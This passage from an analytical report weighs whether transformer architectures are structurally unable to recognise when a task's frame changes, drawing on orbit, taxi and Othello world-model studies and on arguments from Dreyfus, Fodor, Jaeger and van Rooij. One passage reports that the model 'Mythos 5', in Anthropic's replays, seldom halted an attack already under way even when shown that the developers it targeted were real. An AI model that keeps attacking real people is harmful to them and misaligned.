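Premise 4 says that scaling a fixed architecture improves only performance inside frames. Its defenders can accept that newer models succeed where older ones failed, since they never denied that models get better at tasks. They point instead to experiments in which a network learned to predict its data almost perfectly but didn't learn what produced the data. Online posts that make this argument rely on two such experiments, one about planets and one about the board game Othello.

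If an architecture imposes a limit, the resulting error should stay about the same as networks of that design get bigger, and it should survive training aimed directly at it. If training does remove the error from one set of examples, it should come back on new variants of the problem. None of these signs alone is enough to show that a failure is structural. In *AbstentionBench*, for instance, model size made little difference to how often Llama 3.1 declined unanswerable questions, but further training did.

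### The orbit study

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could repeat the step from Johannes Kepler to Isaac Newton. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that also explains much else. The study appeared in July 2025. The people who date it to 2024 in the online posts have probably confused it with a paper about taxis that three of the same researchers published that year.

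The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect).

They then tested whether the network had picked up Newton's law of gravity,

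F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where F is the force between planet and sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They took the planets of our own solar system, supplied the true force at 1% of the points on their orbits, and fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) to predict the rest. A network that already kept track of distances and masses should need few examples. Its predictions were poor.

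Next they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsense. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when it was applied to the answers of a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities.

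That comparison is a little unfair. A heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move, so its mass has almost no effect on its path, and no network could work out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by revealing the true force at two points on each test orbit. The unknown mass also can't explain the whole failure, because the network still did badly in the test on our own solar system, where they had removed the planet's mass from the problem by rescaling the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1.

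They concluded that the network relied on piecemeal rules of thumb that changed with the data, not that a neural network could never find the law. They mention that another group recovered the law with a network designed around Newton's laws of motion, and they consider building in such knowledge promising.

A small experiment at the end of the paper comes closer to testing task recognition. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each given 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked to fill in the other values. They mostly did badly. Any of them could have recited Newton's law, but the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so a model had to realise that the law applied. It then had to write out hundreds of small numbers correctly. We can't tell which of these steps the models failed at, because the experiment used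 only five solar systems and had no version of the prompt that named the force.

### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to three choices in the set-up, one of which was how positions entered the network. Vafa's team had cut each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. When training starts, the network treats bin 3,000 as no closer to bin 3,001 than to bin 12, so it has to learn which bins are neighbours. It only partly learned this, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds in its internal map. A network that can't measure the distance r accurately can't calculate 1/r².

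Using simpler data, a point that swings back and forth, Liu's team measured how the error in this map depends on the number of bins, V, and the amount of training data, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and making up for that takes about 2.2 times as much data. A wider network hardly helps. The error stopped falling once each bin had a vector of about eight numbers, and with 7,000 bins, going from 32 numbers to 768 reduced the error little or even increased it. Someone who tried only wider networks would have seen little change and might have blamed the architecture, when the remedy was to use fewer bins.

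Another remedy is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but small errors then build up from step to step until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Liu's team prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. The network then predicted better than the best version with bins, whatever the amount of data.

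However, the network still modeled orbits as Kepler did, as ellipses. When it was given 100 past positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, the probes could read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

Two positions are enough for Newton because, over a short time Δt,

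next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. The formula also exposes a weakness in the evidence. If we rearrange it, the acceleration is a simple sum of three positions, so a network that holds all three will contain the horizontal and vertical parts of the force in readable form whether or not it "uses" a force. The total size of the force is not a simple sum of positions, and the probes could read that too, so the result is not just an artefact. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes, which are an easier test than the fine-tuning that the original network failed.

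The network with the long history predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy did not favor Newton's law. This gives premise 4 some support. Liu's team chose a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two, so people supplied the frame. Roitblat would count that choice as part of the "anthropogenic debt".

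But a transformer did come to represent forces here, which counts against the claim that the architecture stands in the way. Liu and colleagues call their changes "architectural choices", using the term more broadly than this report has so far. Bins and noise are choices about data. The window is a borderline case, since it limits the input available to the layers but doesn't change the layers.

### Taxis that lose their place

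*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, each with a start, a destination and a series of turns. The networks almost always chose a legal turn. But when the researchers drew the street map implied by one network's routes, they found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

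The networks also performed poorly with detours. The researchers overrode 75% of the turns, each time forcing the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. A network trained on random wanderings produced a valid route 51% of the time. Networks trained on the shortest routes never did, although at least 96% of their routes were valid without detours.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network trained on random wanderings and found an accurate map. For 99.4% of the intersections, its internal representation encoded exactly the right set of legal turns. To check that the network used the map, they changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For nearly every intersection they could test, the network responded at least once by making the move that would have finished the ride from there.

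The network fails because it mistakes one intersection for another. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a vector of 1,600 numbers, so their representations overlap, and when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a different intersection can be stronger. This is usually harmless, because intersections with similar representations tend to allow the same turns. The signal is weakest when a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is at least 20 away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the interference caused by the overlap, the probability of an illegal turn fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

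One could still call this structural, since any network of limited width has to pack things together. To find out, someone would have to train a wider network, or train the same network on more long rides, and see whether the errors remain. Until then, the strange street map is not good evidence that the network lacks a map. Like Mythos 5 and DeepSeek R1, the network contained the relevant information but failed to act on it.

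### Did anybody change the rules of Othello?

According to the online version of the argument, networks trained on Othello fail when the rules change. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

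The network's activations contained a representation of the Othello board. When Li and colleagues edited a disc in this representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, even for positions that no legal game can reach. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven other language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the layout of the board, but neither study involved new rules.

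The claim may come from the taxi paper, in which Vafa and colleagues also forced detours on two of Li's Othello networks, using only legal moves. The network trained on championship games failed immediately, while the one trained on random legal games kept playing almost perfectly. Architecture can't explain the difference, because both networks had the same one. The random games were more varied and far more numerous, with 20 million compared with about 140,000 championship games.

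Two papers from 2026 do vary the rules, though each network learned its rules from the start. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single transformers on two games at once. One pair was ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the outermost trapped discs change colour. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.99 at ordinary Othello and 0.98 at the variant, almost the same as networks trained on only one of the games.

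Many openings are legal in both games, so the network has to infer which game it is playing. The best prediction follows the formula that Xie and colleagues proposed for in-context learning, with two games in place of many tasks. The network's later layers held an estimate, about 90% accurate, of which game was more likely. Chawla and colleagues could control which rules the network followed by adjusting a few components in the middle of it. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello normally got 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one of the games. The adjustments could raise this share to 68% or cut it to 1%.

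The network did discard a possibility when it became very unlikely. In another variant, trapped discs leave the board. After ten moves, only about one in a million random games of this variant would still be legal in ordinary Othello. When a long sequence was legal in both, the network therefore treated it as ordinary Othello and represented the other board poorly (67% accuracy, compared with 99%).

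Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, used a separate network for each version of the rules. The simpler the rules, the harder it was to control the network by editing its internal board, even though probes could still read the board accurately. So a network's predictions may not depend on its internal board, even when probes can read it.

Neither paper trains a network on one set of rules and then switches to another. Such a test would be easy to misread, because a network that has seen only Othello and gets no sign of a change will go on playing Othello, as would a person. A fair test would first show the network some games under the new rules. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports that a chess transformer consistently chose valid moves in situations very unlike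 those in its training data, which hints that transformers can generalize beyond their training.

Even a network that saw no illegal moves in training can show a faint internal sign of them. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) inserted illegal moves into Othello games and measured how much the network's activations changed from move to move. This measure alone ranked an illegal move as more suspicious than a legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The result falls far short of the network flagging illegal moves, but flagging them would require some signal of this kind.

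The orbit study, which also covers Othello, has better evidence for a limit. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the board, to see whether they would give the same answer for different move sequences that led to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, which was no better than an untrained one at 0.71. It tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves, and predicting a legal move requires knowing only which moves are allowed. Its training still helped it learn to identify which colour had more discs, which it did with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained network.

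In a simpler problem, the networks had to track someone stepping left and right along a line of five positions. The transformer scored 0.48, the lowest of the five architectures tested, and an LSTM scored 0.78. Architecture clearly affects performance here, but the difference is one of degree, and the study doesn't show how much a bigger transformer or different training would reduce it.

### Right answers, wrong explanations

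Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) argue in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* that the limit is structural. They tested syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, such as "no presidents are scientists, some lawyers are presidents, so some lawyers are not scientists". Euler Net, a network that takes the premises as pictures of overlapping circles, got 99.8% right on its original test but 56% when the circles had random sizes and positions. After the researchers repeatedly added examples of its mistakes to its training data, it reached 97%, with perfect scores on eight of the 24 valid types of syllogism.

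The error's return on new variants is consistent with a structural limit, but targeted training then mostly fixed it, which we wouldn't expect if the limit were structural. Dong and colleagues stress that no training set can cover every picture, and that even a perfect test score wouldn't prove perfect reasoning. This is true, but few people could meet that standard of proof.

They also gave OpenAI's GPT-5 all 256 forms of syllogism, worded in four ways. It judged 98% to 100% of them correctly, but in each version 15 to 25 of its correct answers came with a wrong explanation. At best, it got both right 93% of the time. The best figures in an earlier study were 47% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4o, so the error has been shrinking. Dong and colleagues argue that it can't disappear, because learning stops once the answers are 100% correct. That would follow only if developers rewarded answers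 alone, and they can reward correct explanations too.

### Three older failures

Predictions of permanent limits have a poor record. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, called block-stacking puzzles the strongest evidence that scaling would not be enough. Even the biggest models failed almost completely when researchers replaced the ordinary words in the puzzles with arbitrary ones. A note later added to the post says that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better. That model had extra training in reasoning, so its result is stronger evidence against a fixed limit than for the idea that size alone is enough.

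The *reversal curse* has lasted longer. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models couldn't answer when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. GPT-4 had the same trouble with real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, but usually couldn't name her son when given her name. Larger models did no better, although models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt.

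The cause seems to be the direction of training, since a model that always predicts the next word is trained to get from Hawthorne to the music and never the other way. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva and colleagues trained models on text running both forwards and backwards, which did far better. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie and colleagues trained a transformer to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, and it beat GPT-4o at recalling the line before a given line of a poem. So the curse is a case where scaling fails and a change in training works, but it concerns remembering facts and has little to do with recognising tasks.

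*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen et al., 2024) found that shuffling the premises of a logic problem, which leaves its logic unchanged, could cut models' accuracy by more than 30%. The models did best when the premises came in the order a proof would use them, which also makes a problem easier for people. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He et al., 2025) found that training models on shuffled premises improved their reasoning.

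*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi et al., 2023) found that adding an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems sharply reduced models' accuracy. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped. Two years later, *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev et al., 2025) found that adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives could more than double a reasoning model's chance of getting a maths problem wrong.

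The three signs of a structural limit turn up unevenly:

| Failure | Flat as models grow? | Survives targeted training? | Returns on new variants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces from orbits | Yes, for wider networks | Not once the inputs and history changed | Not tested |
| Taxi detours | Not tested | Weaker after more varied training | Yes, on long rides |
| Othello detours | Not tested | No, random games cured it | No sign of it |
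| Syllogisms | No, it shrinks in newer models | Mostly not | Yes |
| Reversal curse | Yes | No, if the text also runs backwards | Yes, for each fact learned in one direction |
| Premise order | Unclear | It weakens | Unclear |
| Irrelevant context | Unclear | Not clearly tested, but instructions help | Yes |

Distraction matters most to the argument because framing a problem includes judging which facts are relevant. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues found that Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but were misled when a question resembled a well-known problem, as in the altered river puzzle. Both sets of models are built on transformers, so the difference probably comes from training.

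## Is there a reason in principle why a fixed architecture could not recognise frames?

Experiments can show that a change in training removed one failure, but they can't show that such changes will remove every failure. To establish a permanent limit, a defender of premise 4 needs to argue that no network of a given design, whatever its weights, could work out what a situation calls for. The best-known argument of this kind grew out of a technical problem about painting and moving objects.

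### What an action leaves alone

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a problem while trying to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose object A is red and in the house. A program paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can deduce that A is in the garden, but not that A is blue, because under these rules moving an object could also change its colour.

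The obvious remedy is to add *frame axioms*, statements that moving an object does not change its colour and painting it does not change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these statements. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need nearly 100,000.

People seem to manage with one general assumption, that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. The assumption has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. For example, moving an object changes its colour if it lands in a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express an assumption with such exceptions, because a new fact can add conclusions but never cancel one. Researchers eventually developed logics in which new facts can cancel old conclusions, and according to the encyclopedia, the technical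 problem is more or less solved.

### Dennett's robots

Philosophers saw a harder problem behind the technical one. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* recounts how Daniel Dennett presented it in a 1984 thought experiment. A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The robot knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but it hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

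Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of an action before acting. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They then teach a third robot to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room when the bomb explodes, because it has spent its time identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore.

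The third robot fails because it has to examine each consequence to decide whether to ignore it. Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He saw no easy way to narrow the search, because any fact might bear on any question, as often happens in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that fast searching doesn't help. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to realise that they should look up bananas and mandolins.

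### A rule for every rule

Hubert Dreyfus argued that trying to write down what is relevant leads to an infinite regress. Suppose a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. Most of the facts it has stored, such as the date and the temperature, are still true, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot's designers want to specify which facts it should check again.

1. They write a rule that after moving a container, the robot should check what is inside it. This suits a robot that is making tea.
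2. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, the bare shelf where the cup stood matters more. So the designers write one rule for tea and another for cleaning, and then they need a rule for choosing between them.
3. To choose, the robot has to recognise whether it is making tea or cleaning. It could look for a warm kettle or a wet sponge, but many kitchens contain both, so it needs a rule about which of these signs to trust.
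4. That rule will also be wrong in some situations, for instance when somebody has boiled the kettle and gone out. The robot needs yet another rule to recognise those situations, and so on without end.

People recognise situations without working through an infinite series of rules, so the series must stop somewhere. The AI researcher Drew McDermott observed that people often miss the consequences of what they do, so a robot that stopped early and was sometimes wrong would be no worse than a person. Fodor replied that this doesn't answer the original question of where to stop.

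The regress is a strong objection to a robot that stores its knowledge as sentences and selects among them by explicit rules, like the imagined robot in the encyclopedia. It is much weaker against a system that responds to a situation without first looking up a rule.

### Does the regress reach a transformer?

A transformer weighs relevance by a mechanism known as *attention*. For every word, it computes three lists of numbers: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To process a word, it compares that word's query with the key of each word so far. The comparison consists of multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, which gives a score. The network then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 (leaving out a scaling factor):

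weight of word j = exp(score of word j) / Σ exp(score of word i)

where the sum runs over all the words so far. Finally, it takes an average of the values in which each word counts in proportion to its weight.

Consider the sentence "The robot took the cup from the cupboard, and a spoon fell out of it." Suppose when the network processes "it", the score is 4 for "cup" and 1 each for "robot" and "cupboard". Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(1) is about 2.7, "cup" gets 91% of the weight and the other two get 4.5% each, ignoring the rest of the sentence. The same words could have quite different scores in another sentence, because earlier layers have already mixed in information from the words around them.

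The network computes its queries and keys from numbers that training produced, not from a rule someone wrote saying that the cup matters here. It uses those numbers on every word, so it doesn't need a further rule about when to use them, and there is no regress of rules.

Like Dennett's third robot, a transformer goes through everything. In a text of 1,000 words, each attention head makes about 500,000 comparisons. But each comparison is a short, fixed piece of arithmetic, and many of them happen in parallel. A word with a low weight contributes little, so the network never has to prove that anything is irrelevant. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars had proposed a partly similar solution for minds in general, based on global workspace theory. In that theory, many specialised processes work in parallel and compete to make their results available to all the others, so no central process has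 to examine everything.

Hamlet's problem does return when a model writes out its reasoning, because the model then has to decide when to stop. When a maths problem was missing a number, DeepSeek R1 behaved rather like the third robot, but OpenAI's o1 did so much less, so reasoning at length doesn't inevitably cause this behaviour.

Avoiding the regress also doesn't guarantee that the weights are right. The models that recommended walking to the car wash gave the distance too much weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think the frame problem arises for neural networks too. If it does, the problem becomes whether a way of judging relevance that suited past situations will suit a new one. That depends on how well the network's learning generalises, which can differ from one network to another.

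### Moving between contexts

The philosopher Michael Wheeler divides the frame problem into two. The problem within a context is to pick out what is relevant to an activity already under way. The problem between contexts is to recognise that a different activity is now called for, when nobody has listed all the possible activities.

An animal can solve the problem within a context through the way its body works. A female cricket's ears and nerves respond mainly to the song of males of her species, so she can find a mate without considering and rejecting other sounds. Such a mechanism doesn't explain how an animal could adapt to an open-ended range of activities. Dreyfus had a similar complaint about Rodney Brooks's robots, which react directly to their surroundings instead of reasoning about stored facts. He thought they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem".

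AlphaFold is like the cricket because its design and training data fix what counts as relevant. A language model does move between contexts. It may use the same weights to correct a contract and then to comfort the person who has to sign it. Even a small transformer can do something similar, as Chawla and colleagues' network did with two versions of Othello.

A transformer has no separate mechanism for noticing a change of context. Evidence of a new context is more input, which attention weighs along with everything else. One would expect a long record of the old activity to outweigh a brief sign that it should stop, and Mythos 5's behaviour fits this. In Anthropic's replays, evidence that the developers were real rarely stopped an attack under way, but a warning beforehand usually prevented one. The same network could therefore act differently if the evidence came early enough, which would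 be hard to explain if the architecture made moving between contexts impossible. However, a warning about real people is a familiar kind of message, and Wheeler's problem is hardest for contexts unlike any the system has met.

### Something at stake

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that no algorithm can fully do what living things do when they pick out what matters. Vervaeke, who named relevance realization, is a co-author.

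Jaeger and colleagues define an algorithm as a finite set of coded operations that a general-purpose computer can carry out. It runs inside a formal system that somebody has set up, so it is confined to a small world by definition. It can handle only the problems that its rules contain, explicitly or implicitly. A programmer can supply several frames and rules for choosing between them, but Jaeger and colleagues regard the result as one larger frame that is just as fixed.

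Organisms live in a large world, where the relevant things share no property that a rule could be used to detect. If an organism chose a frame by searching, it would need a frame for that search, and then a frame for choosing that one, which is Dreyfus's regress again. Since organisms do pick out what is relevant, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that they can't be doing it purely by computation.

Their own explanation starts from the way a cell maintains itself. Its enzymes drive the reactions that build its parts, including new enzymes and the membrane that holds them together, and the enzymes could not work without the membrane. A hurricane also keeps its shape for a while, but it doesn't make its own parts. A cell that stops making its parts dies, which gives it a goal that no designer chose, and things in its surroundings can then be good or bad for it. What an organism wants, what it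 can do and what its surroundings offer keep changing one another, so nobody could list all the possibilities in advance.

An algorithm's goals come from a programmer or a reward. Jaeger and colleagues say this is also true of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does well. The system doesn't want the reward the way an animal wants food, because nothing happens to it if it fails.

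Like the hint at the end of Riedl's thesis, this is a much stronger claim than premise 4. If it is right, a new architecture, an added component or a better harness won't be enough either.

### Replies to the argument from life

The claim that algorithms live in small worlds "by definition" is true of a network's operations, since engineers have fixed how it multiplies and adds numbers. That doesn't mean anyone has fixed which situations the network can deal with. No one gave GPT-6 Astra a list of the hidden goals in ARC-AGI-3, yet it inferred nearly all of them. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that its training had implicitly coded those goals. But if "implicitly" covers everything a network can do, the small-world claim doesn't rule out any ability.

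It would also apply to organisms. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison, and Jaeger and colleagues count this as a basic form of relevance realization. They also describe it as an evolved habit with very little flexibility, produced by endless trial and error among the bacterium's ancestors. A language model's habits come from trial and error in training, and the model can tell a contract from a joke and sometimes correct a mistaken question, which no bacterium can do. So even if the bacterium has something the model lacks, it isn't the ability to recognise and change frames that premise 2 requires.

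The bacterium does have something at stake, but an assistant mostly needs to work out what matters to somebody else. The visitor in Savage's kitchen who makes toast for the allergic child is in no danger from the eggs. Jaeger and colleagues might reply that the visitor understands the danger only because the visitor can also be hurt. Perhaps people learn about harm that way, but Jaeger and colleagues haven't shown that it is the only way. The best models were about as good as people at the scenarios in CORE-100, where the need for a car or a van mattered only to the person asking.

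Jaeger and colleagues claim only that algorithms can't capture relevance realization *completely*. They compare this limit with Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and they accept that a program can partly imitate relevance realization. A partial imitation could still recognise frames as well as people do, since people overlook things too.

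They also discuss an objection based on the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computer could fully model a self-maintaining system. Mossio and colleagues showed in 2009 that a computer could simulate Rosen's own model. Jaeger and colleagues respond that the parts of a real cell have to build one another out of matter, whereas a simulation only repeats calculations. This difference is real, but it is a poor reason to doubt a program's judgement, because a program that decides whether an instruction still makes sense only has to produce a decision.

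### What would tell the two views apart?

If every success by a machine counts as imitation, no behaviour could distinguish the two views. A useful test needs a case where the two sides expect different results. Jaeger and colleagues hold that some part of a large world always escapes formal description. One could reasonably infer that, however varied a model's training, its error rate on changes unlike any in that training will level off above the human rate.

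To test this, researchers could give people and models the same long assignment, such as doing the accounts for a small shop, and arrange for it to stop making sense halfway through. The shop might change hands, or the owner might turn out to need the figures for a divorce rather than a tax return. Nobody would announce the change or offer a reward for spotting it, and the researchers would invent the changes after the models had finished training. They would also include harmless changes, so that constantly reporting problems would not count as success.

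If models trained on more varied work caught up with people at noticing newly invented changes, it would be hard to maintain that this requires a living body. A lasting gap would be weaker evidence that a body is needed, because poor training could also cause it. The researchers could also vary the stakes by giving some copies of a model a budget that they must earn to keep running. Jaeger and colleagues would presumably expect little from this, because they don't regard a motive imposed from outside as the system's own.

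### Five kinds of impossibility

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts arguments against language models by exactly what would be impossible if they were correct. The task is to produce language at a human level, which would include recognising what a conversation calls for.

| What is supposed to be missing | The claim | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Any program | No ordinary computer could do it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems |
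| A fast program | A computer could do it, but would take impractically long | Fodor's argument from the frame problem |
| A way to learn it | A fast program exists, but a model can't learn it from a practical amount of data | Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world |
| Room for it in the network | Networks of this kind can't contain the procedure | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" |
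| A computation at all | Producing human language isn't a computational process | Jaeger and colleagues' argument |

Guerzhoy doesn't discuss Jaeger and colleagues, but their argument fits the last row. Fodor's argument is a conjecture, because the frame problem is intractable only in the general case and nobody claims that people always solve it exactly.

The natural reading of Premise 4 is that the architecture prevents the network from implementing the procedure. This was true of some older language models. An *n-gram model* predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, and Guerzhoy points out that it can't add two numbers of arbitrary length. However large its tables are, it uses only a few words at a time.

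Transformers are limited in a different way, because a single pass through a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of steps one after another. A transformer can take more steps if it writes down intermediate results and reads them again, as people do in long multiplication. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that the number of written steps greatly affects which problems transformers can solve. If that number can grow as some fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that also grows as some fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists usually treat these problems as the practically solvable ones.

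The theorem concerns a somewhat idealised transformer, and the number of steps it allows could be impractically large. But it removes the simplest reason for premise 4. If a reasonably fast program can recognise when a frame is wrong, then some set of weights lets a transformer do so by writing out its steps. A defender of premise 4 must therefore argue either that no such program exists or that training won't find the right weights.

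The human brain is another reason to doubt that a fixed design is the obstacle. Its broad anatomy is much the same from one adult to the next, and people learn mainly by changing the connections within it. The comparison isn't exact, because a brain keeps changing its connections, while a company usually freezes a model's weights before releasing it. So the brain shows that some fixed design can revise frames, but the brain may be able to do this only because it keeps learning.

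Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments, when stated precisely, are about learning. Sceptics often say that a network lacks some mechanism, such as a model of the world. Large networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the question is whether training on text will produce the missing one.

### A proof that learning is hopeless

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that it won't. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it. Dr. Ingenia has perfect data, as many samples as time allows, and any learning method anyone will ever invent.

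The proof also sets a very low standard for success. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that a person might show in situation s. A program that chose at random would pick a human-like behaviour with probability |B_s|/|B|. Dr. Ingenia needs to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, such that

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the length of the description of a situation and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, for instance, the program has to be right only slightly more than 1% of the time. The learning method doesn't even have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so isn't negligible.

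To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives random samples of questions with their yes-or-no answers, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver must say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, assuming, as most experts do, that certain well-known hard problems have no fast solution.

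The rest of the proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that always meets the low standard.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Run it several times and test each program it produces on new samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because the method would probably have found something better than guessing.
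5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

An intractable problem may be manageable for short inputs, but the work grows very rapidly as inputs get longer. Suppose a method needs 2ⁿ steps for an input of length n, and a computer performs a billion steps a second. With n = 60 it would take about 37 years, and with n = 100 about 40 trillion years. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but will behave differently from people in exponentially many situations. They add that building the mind in pieces would not help, because a fast way to build and join the pieces would also be a fast way to build the whole.

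### What the proof leaves out

The mathematics may be sound, but it doesn't support the conclusion about people. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the samples in step 2 have nothing to do with human behaviour. They can come from any source, provided a computer can generate them quickly. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source. Computer scientists already knew that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn from examples. To support their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would need a proof that human behaviour is one of the sources that are too hard to learn from.

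Guerzhoy shows the gap by applying the proof to other tasks. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same steps apply. The proof would then imply that no machine could learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012. It would also imply that no machine could learn to tell whether an image is darker or lighter than medium grey, which is trivially easy.

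Human behaviour is highly structured. People mostly speak in grammatical sentences and make legal moves at chess, so a learner can rule out a huge number of possibilities before it starts.

A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including algorithms designed to be impossible to learn from their output, such as encrypting messages by hand with a secret key. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. They can do much more with pen and paper, but the data might then include their written steps, which would make the algorithm easier to learn. No person or machine could learn to predict the encrypted messages without the key, so it would be odd to count this as a failure of intelligence.

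Guerzhoy claims only to have refuted the proof that machines can't learn to behave like people, not to have proved that they can. Van Rooij and Guest (2026) still treat the proof's result as established in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*.

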